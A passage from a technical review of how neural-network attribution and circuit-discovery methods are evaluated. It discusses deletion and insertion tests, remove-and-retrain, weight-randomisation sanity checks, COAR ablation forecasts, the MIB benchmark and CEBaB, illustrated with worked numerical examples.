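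The new networks resemble ordinary ones more than Tracr's do. Their weights have a similar distribution, and when the researchers removed everything that ACDC had rejected, the new networks' accuracy correlated more strongly with that of ordinary networks (0.80, compared with 0.57 for Tracr's). However, each new network performs only one task, unlike a language model, which performs many.

Even when a circuit is planted, which components count as part of it depends on the baseline. The training allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant to the output. If it always adds 2, replacing its activation with one from another input has no effect, but setting the activation to zero lowers the output by 2. In one of the networks, setting a typical component outside the circuit to zero changed 75 per cent of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely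 true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

### When the score prefers the wrong circuit

For most networks, nobody knows the true circuit, so researchers judge a proposed one by its *faithfulness*. They replace everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the output matches the full network's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the better circuit gets the higher score, using ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in ordinary language models.

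In one test, researchers exchanged some parts of each known circuit for others, then compared pairs of the altered circuits that were the same size. They counted a circuit as better if it more often gave the full network's answer on new prompts when they replaced all activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. When the faithfulness score used the same kind of replacement, it ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs, depending on the InterpBench task.

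Using zeros made the score much less reliable. On one task, the score ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 72 per cent of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In these cases, the circuit ranked higher matched the full network's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Some of this disagreement comes from the test's design, since Geng and colleagues always used activations from other prompts to decide which circuit was better.

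The problem also affects circuits that researchers find in practice. When Geng and colleagues compared circuits that ACDC and three other methods had found in ordinary language models, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. They attribute the errors partly to the replaced signals, which make the circuit run on inputs it would not normally receive. To test this, they selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the original signals, which reversed the ranking in 96 of them.

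## Tests that remove features or scramble the network

Most networks contain no planted effect, so researchers usually have to test attribution methods on ordinary networks and data. In the most common tests, they remove the features that a method ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. In others, they scramble the network's weights and check whether the saliency map changes.

### Deletion and insertion curves

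A deletion test replaces features with an uninformative value one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. An insertion test starts with a blank input and adds the features in the same order. A good ranking then makes the output rise quickly, so a larger area is better. For images, deletion tests usually replace pixels with zero, but insertion tests usually start from a blurred copy instead of a blank image (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*).

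Suppose a hospital's network computes a risk score from two tests and two symptoms, each of which is 1 if positive and 0 if not:

score = 0.7 × max(test 1, test 2) + 0.2 × fever + 0.1 × cough

A patient with all four has a score of 1. One attribution method ranks the features as test 1, test 2, fever, cough. Another puts test 2 last, because test 1 already accounts for the 0.7. If a removed feature becomes 0, the scores are:

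| Features removed or added | Deletion, test 2 second | Deletion, test 2 last | Insertion, test 2 second | Insertion, test 2 last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average (area) | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.825 | 0.9 |

The ranking that puts test 2 second does better on deletion, and the ranking that puts it last does better on insertion. Both are reasonable, because lowering the score requires removing both tests, but adding one is enough to raise it.

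No ranking is best at every step of the deletion test either. Removing the fever lowers the score most if we remove one feature, but removing both tests lowers it most if we remove two. Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the best area also identifies the best set of features of every size, but they assume that each best set contains the smaller best sets, which isn't true here.

They also treat the two curves as equivalent when both use the same replacement value. This is true for their formula, which deletes the least important features first, but not for the usual deletion test, as the table shows. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that, in practice, some attribution methods score well when researchers remove the most important features first and badly when they remove the least important first.

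### When the blanking causes the drop

Blanking part of an image makes it unlike the images the network was trained on, so the output may fall because of the blanking itself and not because of what it hides. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of each photograph's pixels with the average colour, the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.7 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

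Blanking can also push predictions towards one particular class, which researchers call *missingness bias*. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a network that detects brain tumours in scans. Blacking out irrelevant areas changed its prediction from "tumour" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A removal-based method such as LIME or SHAP would attribute part of the diagnosis to those areas.

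To measure the bias, they compare how often the network predicts each class with and without blanking, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If it predicts "tumour" for 50 per cent of the complete scans but for only 10 per cent of the blanked ones, the bias is

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.37

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so blanking may distort predictions even when the bias is zero. Some shifts aren't errors, because random blanking sometimes hides the tumour itself. However, predictions still shifted towards "healthy" when Sridhar and colleagues didn't blank the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

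They add a small linear layer to adjust the network's output scores, and train only this layer to make the prediction for a blanked input match the original prediction for the complete input. On eight medical data sets of images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining the whole network. On the brain scans, it also improved the explanations from LIME and SHAP, according to a removal-based measure. But those explanations describe the adjusted network, so they don't establish which features mattered to the original one.

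The choice of replacement value can also determine which attribution method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 methods using 11 kinds of replacement, including zeros, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement. The insertion ranking was more stable, but 80 per cent of the insertion score came from steps where the images were highly off-distribution. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion mostly rewards methods that quickly bring a blank image back into distribution.

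None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the images close to the training data. With most of them, the network confidently predicted some class even when the replacement filled the entire image. Picard and colleagues propose generating, for each network, a replacement image that sets the activations in its second-to-last layer to zero. This improved the trade-off, but networks are then no longer tested with the same replacement.

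### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues deal with unfamiliar images by training a new network on them. They call the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10 to 90 per cent of each image, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
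4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The further accuracy falls, the better the ranking. They train five networks for each condition, because training results vary.

They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They removed the features in the worst possible order, leaving the informative ones until last. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, which made the worst ranking look good. With retraining, it didn't fall until the 12 useless features were gone.

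The main experiment tested 18 versions of attribution methods on three sets of photographs. The table shows some of the accuracies in per cent for ImageNet and for Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs on which the unaltered accuracy was 66.7 per cent. SmoothGrad-Squared averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image. Lower is better in the first two columns and higher is better in the last:

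| Ranking | ImageNet, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 37.2 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
| Integrated Gradients (IG) | 68.2 | 60.3 | 62.6 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 | 55.3 |

Hooker and colleagues concluded that gradients and IG are no better than a random guess at finding the important pixels, and often worse. I doubt this because of the last column. Removing the top 90 per cent leaves the pixels that IG ranked lowest, and a new network classified birds almost as well from these (60.3 per cent) as from the pixels that IG ranked highest (62.6 per cent). Both results were far better than with random pixels, so both ends of IG's ranking contained useful pixels.

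This probably happened because the ranking kept the signs of the scores, so the pixels that most strongly lowered the class score ranked last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores first, gradients and IG did slightly better than random. The new network may also have learned from the pattern of the removed pixels, which can trace a bird's outline.

A deeper objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the attributions describe. Suppose the hospital's two tests always agree and its network uses only test 1. A correct attribution gives test 1 all the credit. If we remove test 1 and retrain, the new network learns to use test 2, so accuracy stays the same and the correct attribution gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that duplicated features can delay the drop in accuracy, and recommend looking for a sharp fall once all the copies are gone. But that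 wouldn't help here, because a correct attribution ranks test 2 as low as any useless feature.

ROAR measures how much information about the label the removed features contained, whether or not the original network used it. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show this with an example in which the input is two coin flips and the label is the first flip. Suppose an attribution method correctly reports which coin each network relies on. Removing that coin and retraining lowers accuracy only if it is the first one. A fake method that always names the first coin, without examining the network, gets a better ROAR score.

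A similar problem appeared in bird photographs. New networks still reached 71 per cent accuracy when the images lacked a random half of their pixels, but only 28 per cent when they lacked a random rectangle covering half of the image. Neither choice depends on the network, but a network can probably fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours, which is impossible for a whole missing bird. Blurring an attribution map makes the removed area more compact, and this improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score on ROAD, a later variant of the test, in 78 of 81.

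Blurring a map can't add information about the network, but it could average out noise, so some of the improvement in score may reflect a more accurate map. That explanation doesn't apply to the rectangle's better score. The same bias may explain part of SmoothGrad-Squared's lead, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that the method tended to remove whole objects.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, change the network rather than the image. They compute a saliency map, replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers, and recompute the map. They then scramble the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend on what the network learned, and a developer can't use it to find faults in the network. In another test, they train a network on randomly shuffled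 labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compare its maps with those of a normally trained network.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Those from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU, stayed almost the same however much of the network was randomized. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no neural network.

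After Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of layers, IG's map still showed the outline of a bird, and its ranking of pixels by absolute score was still similar to the original ranking. But the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because black pixels always score zero against a black baseline, whatever the weights are, so even a random network produces a map in the shape of an MNIST digit.

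An unchanged map isn't always a fault. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that a digit is the only thing in an MNIST image, so a trained network and a random one could both respond to it. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks with two objects in each image, such as a digit and a rectangle, and trained one network to identify the digit and another the added shape. In their example maps, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and the maps differed from those of a random network. The method's earlier failure may therefore have been due partly to the choice of images.

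Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identify two further problems. One is that a common measure of similarity between maps depends on their covariance, so two maps of unrelated random noise score almost perfectly on the test. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well.

The other problem is that scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake in a photograph, the output can't either, whatever the upper layers do. An accurate map should then leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling. In a network with connections that skip layers, scrambling may barely change the output. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated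 with the original ones.

The result can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a medical-image classifier that produces its own explanations. After the network was completely scrambled, its new explanation maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old ones, which suggests that almost nothing had changed. But the top 10 per cent of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what one would expect by chance.

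Passing the test is at most a necessary condition for a good attribution method. For example, a program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and display the noise as a saliency map. Any change to the weights would change the whole map, so the program would pass, even though its maps would contain no information about which features matter. Failing is informative only if the correct map should have changed. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) therefore uses the test only as an additional diagnostic. For SplitLRP, one of the methods it examines, the maps from before and after scrambling the last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00.

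### How far the measures agree

Removal tests and scrambling tests can contradict each other. Binder and colleagues blurred image regions in order of their attributions and recorded how fast the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers in shares, clearly beat plain gradients and IG. But guided backpropagation does much worse than plain gradients and IG when researchers scramble the weights. *qZACH-ViT* likewise reports that RISE did well on removal tests, but that its maps before and after scrambling had a cosine similarity close to 1. The paper therefore treats RISE's removal scores with caution.

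Removal-based measures agree only partly with one another. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how such measures rank attribution methods across several document-reading models and data sets. One of them, sensitivity-n, removes sets of n features and checks whether the change in the output matches the sum of their attributions. Its rankings correlated at about 0.5 to 0.65 with those of several other measures. Two measures did not correlate with any of the rest.

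*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a simple predictor from the attributions and scores how well the predictor reproduces the model's outputs on new data. For a given model and data set, the rank correlation between this score and a common removal-based measure was 0.45.

Two measures can have a low correlation even when neither is faulty. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing definitions of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as deletion and insertion do in the hospital example. When a researcher reports only one measure, the choice of measure therefore partly determines which explanation ranks higher.

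Sometimes one method wins on nearly every measure. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared 15 methods on nine measures across three data sets and two kinds of network. A version of IG that averages over baselines of random noise came first on seven measures and second on the other two. It beat methods that need much more computation and use image generators to find a curved path from the baseline to the image. When Kavak and Wachinger replaced those curved paths with straight lines between the same endpoints, the results were as good or better. The measures covered localisation and sensitivity to the predicted class as well as removal, so a quirk of one test is unlikely to explain the lead.

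### Scoring a method on its own objective

Like CXPlain, any method based on removing features has an advantage in a test that removes features. For the linear function 3x₁ + 2x₂ from the first section and the input (2, 5), the gradient ranks x₁ first, while IG with a baseline of zero ranks x₂ first. If the test replaces features with zero, removing x₂ lowers the output more, so IG has the better ranking. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the output changes by an average of 1.5 through x₁ and 1 through x₂, so the gradient has the better ranking. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models in general, IG and RISE are optimal on deletion with zeros, whereas plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal with added noise.

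Some methods optimise the test score itself. Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce attribution maps. In each training step, they keep only the highest-ranked pixels, vary how many they keep, and reward the second network if the classifier's output stays close to the original. This directly improves the area under the insertion curve, so the method's high insertion and deletion scores mainly show that the training worked. The good results they report on other measures, including a scrambling test, are more informative.

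Kavak and Wachinger criticise DiffIG, a version of IG, for the same reason. DiffIG chooses its path with the help of a model trained to predict the difference between insertion and deletion scores, and its designers use the same difference to evaluate DiffIG. But DiffIG kept 96 to 99 per cent of its best score without this guidance, so most of its success came from averaging over many paths.

Optimising a removal score is reasonable for someone who wants to know which pixels would lower the output most if they were black. The deletion score then measures how well the method found those pixels, but it doesn't show that the network relies on them in ordinary photographs. Testing the method with a replacement it wasn't trained with would at least show whether the ranking depends on the black patches.

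## Tests against interventions actually carried out

Deletion and insertion tests use only a method's ranking of the features. Many attribution scores are in the same units as the network's output, so we can also treat their sizes as forecasts. For example, a score of 0.2 for the fever in the hospital's network means that removing the fever should lower the risk score by 0.2. To test such a method, researchers choose an intervention that they didn't use to compute the scores and add up the scores of the parts it will change. They then run the altered network and compare the change in its output with that sum.

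The test doesn't require a list of true effects, because running the altered network gives the correct answer. It can also reveal errors that single removals miss. In the hospital example, where one positive test adds 0.7 to the risk score and a second adds nothing more, a method that removes one feature at a time gives both tests a score of 0. Adding these scores gives a forecast of no change when we remove both tests, but the risk score falls by 0.7. The Shapley values, 0.35 for each test, give the correct forecast for removing both, but they give a forecast of a 0.35 fall for removing only one, which actually changes nothing. No pair of fixed scores gives correct forecasts for removing either test alone and for removing both, so the best scores depend on which interventions we want to forecast.

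### Forecasting random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, built an attribution method around such forecasts. They call it COAR, short for component attribution via regression. For a given input, COAR approximates the output of an ablated network as

output ≈ b + Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the score of component i, b is a constant, and the sum covers only the components left intact. COAR computes the scores in two steps:

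1. Ablate a random set of components, run the network on the input and record the output. Repeat this many times with new random sets of the same size.
2. Use linear regression to find the scores and the constant that best fit the recorded outputs.

Shah and colleagues ablated components by setting their weights to zero. As the output, they used the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, which is positive when the network is right. They tested COAR on three image classifiers:

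| Network and images | Components | Share ablated | Ablations used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 200,000 |

Shah and colleagues then ablated new random sets. For each test image, they measured the correlation between the forecasts and the actual outputs. On the ResNet-50, where each test ablated about 1,136 filters at once, COAR's average correlation was 0.65. The best alternative, which ablates each filter separately and adds up the effects, reached 0.34. Conductance and internal influence, which they computed with Integrated Gradients (IG), had low correlations on all three networks.

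COAR's forecasts explain roughly 42 per cent of the variation and those from single ablations roughly 12 per cent, estimated by squaring the correlations. Even COAR therefore leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the forecasts are the right size, since halving every forecast would leave it unchanged.

The single-filter effects were exact, but their sum poorly forecasts the effect of ablating over a thousand filters together. Conductance and internal influence were not designed to forecast ablations, so their low correlations don't show that they are bad measures of what they were designed to measure. COAR also had an advantage because Shah and colleagues had fitted its scores to random ablations of the same size. It used more runs than the single ablations did, but it still beat the alternatives with two to five times fewer runs.

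On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the researchers also tested larger ablations than those used for fitting. The correlation fell slightly, from 0.74 with 10 per cent of the filters ablated to 0.70 with 12.5 per cent and 0.68 with 15 per cent. But the new sets were still random, so they rarely contained both members of a particular pair. In the hospital example, suppose each feature has a 10 per cent chance of being absent. The regression then gives each test a score of only 0.07, because a test matters only in the one case in ten where the other is missing. It forecasts a fall of 0.14 when both tests are removed, but the actual fall is 0.7. COAR can therefore forecast random ablations well and still underestimate the effect of removing two components that back each other up.

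Scores can also be tested by forecasting the effect of ablating a deliberately chosen set of components. Shah and colleagues used COAR to reduce the ResNet-50's accuracy on chain-link fences. They looked for filters with much higher scores on images of fences than on other images, and ablated the top eight. Accuracy on fences fell from 66 to 20 per cent, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. The ablation also lowered accuracy on sketches of fences. This confirms that the eight filters together matter much more for fences than for other classes, but not that each filter's score is accurate.

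Shah and colleagues caution that ablating a filter differs from removing it. A filter with zero weights is still part of the network, and later layers receive activations unlike those they received in training. COAR predicts the change that this ablation causes. COAR also worked when fitted to other kinds of ablation, but each kind requires its own scores.

### Later forecasting methods

COAR is one of several methods that fit a linear model to the results of many interventions. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) groups it with LIME and with datamodels, which do the same for training examples, and notes that a linear model leaves out the relationships between components.

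*Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) argues for adding terms for joint effects. It studies networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Three measurements of a jet can vary together in ways that the relationships between pairs of them don't explain. In the hospital example, one extra term for having both tests would make every forecast exact. But the ResNet-50 has about 258 million pairs of filters, so researchers can't fit a term for each pair.

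*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies the same approach to the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. Its method, AttriCoT, intervenes on earlier steps, measures how the probabilities of later steps change, and fits a linear regression. Each run provides data about all the later steps, so the number of runs grows with the number of steps rather than the number of pairs of steps.

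*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) trains an estimator to predict the effects of ablating regions of an image. For each training example, the method runs the model with 32 random combinations of regions ablated. The estimator learns to predict the results from the model's attention, using one weight per attention head. More complex estimators were no more accurate. Like CXPlain's second network, the trained estimator can quickly predict effects for new inputs.

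A test is more demanding when the scores were not fitted to any ablations. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) computes how strongly each component of a language model should influence later attention heads or feedforward layers. To check the scores, it subtracts the component's output from the input to an attention or feedforward layer and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Within each layer, the correlation between the scores and the measured damage was 0.72 to 0.96, across models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. These correlations are high for scores computed without ablations, but the experiment cut off one component at a time, so it didn't test forecasts for groups of components.

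A few exact measurements can also improve many estimates that take less compute. Zhang and Wang describe Guided-AP, which runs a small number of real activation patches, uses the results to model attribution patching's errors, and corrects the estimates for the components it hasn't patched.

### A benchmark for language models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding the components and connections that a language model uses for a task. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, school science questions, and completing sentences with the right name, as in the example with Mary and John.

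Each method scores the connections in the model. Mueller and colleagues use the scores to build circuits of different sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. They replace the activations outside each circuit with activations from a second prompt, which usually has a different answer, and measure how far the model still prefers the original answer. If m is the original answer's lead over the other answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

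(m with the circuit − m with everything replaced) / (m of the full model − m with everything replaced)

For example, if the lead is 4 in the full model, −4 with everything replaced and 2 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that normally lower the lead.

MIB summarises faithfulness across circuit sizes in two ways. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the average faithfulness, so higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the average distance of the faithfulness from 1, so zero is best. A faithfulness of 1.5 therefore raises the CPR but counts as an error of 0.5 in the CMD. The CPR is useful for finding components that help with a task, and the CMD is useful for finding circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour, including its weaknesses.

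The table shows some of the CMD results. One IG version averages gradients while blending the two inputs, and the other does so while blending the activations inside the model:

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, colours | Llama, easy science | Llama, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run | not run |
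| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the IG version that blends inputs performs best on average by both measures. But its lead depends on the model. For Llama, the largest of the four, Arora and colleagues report an average CMD of 0.10 for this version and 0.08 for both plain attribution patching and their own method, RelP. The IG version still beat attribution patching on Llama's CPR in all five tasks.

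Exact patching did surprisingly poorly on Qwen, given that it measures the true effect of each connection. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. They used fewer prompts because exact patching is slow, and the effects of replacing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of replacing many together. Single-filter ablations had the second problem in the COAR experiments. But a method that considers many connections at once by learning which to keep wasn't the best either.

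Exact patching also did badly on a network with a known circuit. It got 0.28 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and random scores got 0.44. The IG version that blends activations got 0.81. Noise from a small sample would normally move the result towards chance, not below it, so the small number of prompts probably doesn't fully explain the low score.

MIB only partly tests forecasts. A method's scores imply that the low-scoring parts of the model can be replaced without changing its preference, and the researchers check this on new prompts, some with names that were not in the public data. But only the order of the scores affects the result, so a method could overestimate every effect tenfold and still rank first.

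### Later entries

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition based on MIB in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores from plain attribution patching, the two IG versions and edge pruning, which learns which connections to keep. Over three combinations of model and task, this gave an average CPR of 1.83, up from 1.59 for the best earlier method, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03.

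The CMD for Qwen on the questions about colours also improved, but only by 0.01, from 0.05 to 0.04, on the private prompts used for the competition. Mondorf and colleagues report the 0.05 for the earlier method. Arad and colleagues' summary table lists 0.08 instead, which matches the earlier method's result on the public test prompts.

In another entry, Nikankin and colleagues drew repeated samples of the training data and discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples. They then filled a set proportion of the circuit with positively scored connections, and the rest with the remaining connections whose scores were largest in magnitude. Arad and colleagues credit this method with especially strong CMD results, such as 0.01 for Qwen on names. But for Llama on questions about colours, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the IG version that blends inputs. A third entry,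 which scored whole paths through the model, had a CMD on names of 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for Qwen. Good results on one model are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

### How much the results vary with the data

Even exact effects differ from prompt to prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small across many prompts of the same kind. The standard deviation of the exact effects was often close to half their mean, while that of the attribution patching estimates often exceeded their mean.

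The exact effects vary because the network responds differently to different prompts, not because of measurement error. Their average can still be reliable. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 5 per cent of the mean. A circuit built from the averages can be less reliable, because it includes only the connections above a cut-off. A small change in the averages can move connections across the cut-off and change the circuit considerably.

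To measure this, Méloux and colleagues created 100 data sets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats, and found a circuit for each. They calculated the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.561. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Using freshly generated prompts or paraphrases raised the overlap to about 0.8. Drawing with repeats leaves out more than a third of the original prompts on average, which may explain the lower figure of 0.561.

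The settings of the search can matter even more. In one task, the model must complete a date with a later year than the one in the prompt. On a Llama model with about a billion weights, two versions of the same IG-based method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections for this task, with only three connections in common. Yet each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20 per cent of the prompts. Some of the mismatch comes from the circuits' different sizes, but all 10 connections in the smaller circuit could have been in the larger one. As with the hospital's two tests, more than one set of components may be enough to produce the same behaviour, so a small overlap doesn't prove that either circuit is wrong.

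Other results are harder to interpret because the circuits were poor. On the names task, every circuit the researchers found in this model disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of the prompts. The instability of these circuits is therefore weak evidence that better circuits would also be unstable.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers always report the overlap between circuits found from resampled data, and tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Reporting how much benchmark scores vary under resampling would also help, since many MIB entries differ by only 0.01 or 0.02.

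### Rewriting the input

Some causes don't correspond to any single input feature or component. In a restaurant review, for instance, the quality of the food can affect many words. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) therefore asked people to rewrite reviews so that one aspect of the restaurant experience changed and everything else stayed the same. A writer could change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" but keep the praise for the decor and the complaint about the rude waiter.

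CEBaB started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and grew to 15,089 texts by adding versions edited to change what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise. Five people checked each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99 per cent of the edits, the majority agreed that the chosen aspect had changed as intended.

The measured effect of an edit is the network's output for the rewritten review minus its output for the original. An explanation method must predict this difference without using the rewritten review. Abraham and colleagues score the predictions in three ways, by comparing the direction of the predicted and measured changes, their size, or both.

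The ratings also make it possible to compare effects on the network with effects on human readers. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive. The network is BERT, a language model that the researchers trained to predict the ratings:

| Aspect | Change in BERT's prediction | Change in readers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
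| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

BERT ranks the aspects in the same order as readers but gives service more weight than they do. The effect of service on readers' ratings is 0.98 stars, so an explanation that gave this figure for BERT would be wrong.

A very simple baseline outperformed most explanation methods. To predict the effect of making the food terrible, for example, the baseline finds another real review with terrible food and the same ratings for service, ambiance and noise, runs the network on it, and subtracts the output for the original review. This gave the best or joint best results for both the direction and the size of the effect. Only two other methods, a regression on the aspects and a method that removes a concept from the network's internal representation, matched the best result on any measure.

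This comparison was not entirely fair, because the baseline and the regression received the intended change and estimates of all four aspects, whereas several competitors received neither. One of these, TCAV, measures how sensitive the output is to a small move in the direction of a concept, so it can't distinguish changing a text to say the food is terrible from removing any mention of the food. The baseline also came close to carrying out the intervention, because it ran the network on a real text with the desired properties.

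No method could have predicted the effect of every edit perfectly, because a writer can describe terrible lobster in many ways and the network may respond differently to each. Abraham and colleagues define the true effect as an average over these possible wordings but usually estimate it from a single rewritten review. Some of each method's error therefore comes from the writer's choice of words.

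A newer benchmark, *LIBERTy* (2026), uses structural counterfactuals, which change one variable in a structural causal model, keep the noise terms fixed and recompute everything that depends on that variable. For example, if crowding makes a restaurant loud and its service slow, reducing the crowding also changes the loudness and the service. Such a benchmark can therefore include indirect effects, whereas CEBaB's writers held the other aspects constant. However, its results also depend on whether the causal model is right.

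### Choosing the intervention to forecast

A forecasting test can show whether a method's scores predict the result of a particular intervention on a particular kind of input. If two methods are used to predict the result of the same intervention, the one with smaller errors on new cases is better for that purpose, whatever axioms it satisfies. But the test can't show which intervention's result researchers should predict.

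As in deletion tests, that choice affects the ranking of methods. In MIB, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 for GPT-2 on names when researchers computed the scores with activations from a second prompt, and 0.29 when they used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the evaluation also uses activations from a second prompt. An evaluation with average activations might have favoured the other version. Méloux and colleagues also found that varying the amount of noise added to a prompt changed which connections appeared in the circuit.

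Predicting the effect of one component is also a different task from choosing a group of components. GIM, a gradient-based method, is designed to find faithful sets of connections. When Zhang and Wang used it to estimate the effects of individual components, it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On GPT-2's names task, its error was 55 per cent, about three times that of attribution patching. These results don't show that GIM fails to find faithful sets of connections.

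The best intervention to test is the one the user plans to make or is worried about. A developer who wants to shrink a network by deleting filters should test the method's forecasts by setting the filters' weights to zero, and include the sets of filters that the method recommends deleting as well as random sets.

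## What attributions that add up cannot reveal

Many users want to know what a small change to an input would do. A loan applicant may ask whether a slightly higher income would raise the network's score, and a developer may ask whether a background feature affects the output at all. Users cannot safely infer either answer from Integrated Gradients (IG) or Shapley values. A positive score does not guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not guarantee that the feature has no effect.

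Two functions of one feature, x and 3x − 2x², show why. Both are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, completeness requires the feature's score to equal the change in the output, so IG and the Shapley value are 1 for both functions. But at the input, the first function has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of 3 − 4 = −1. Raising x to 1.1 increases the first output to 1.1 and decreases the second to 0.88.

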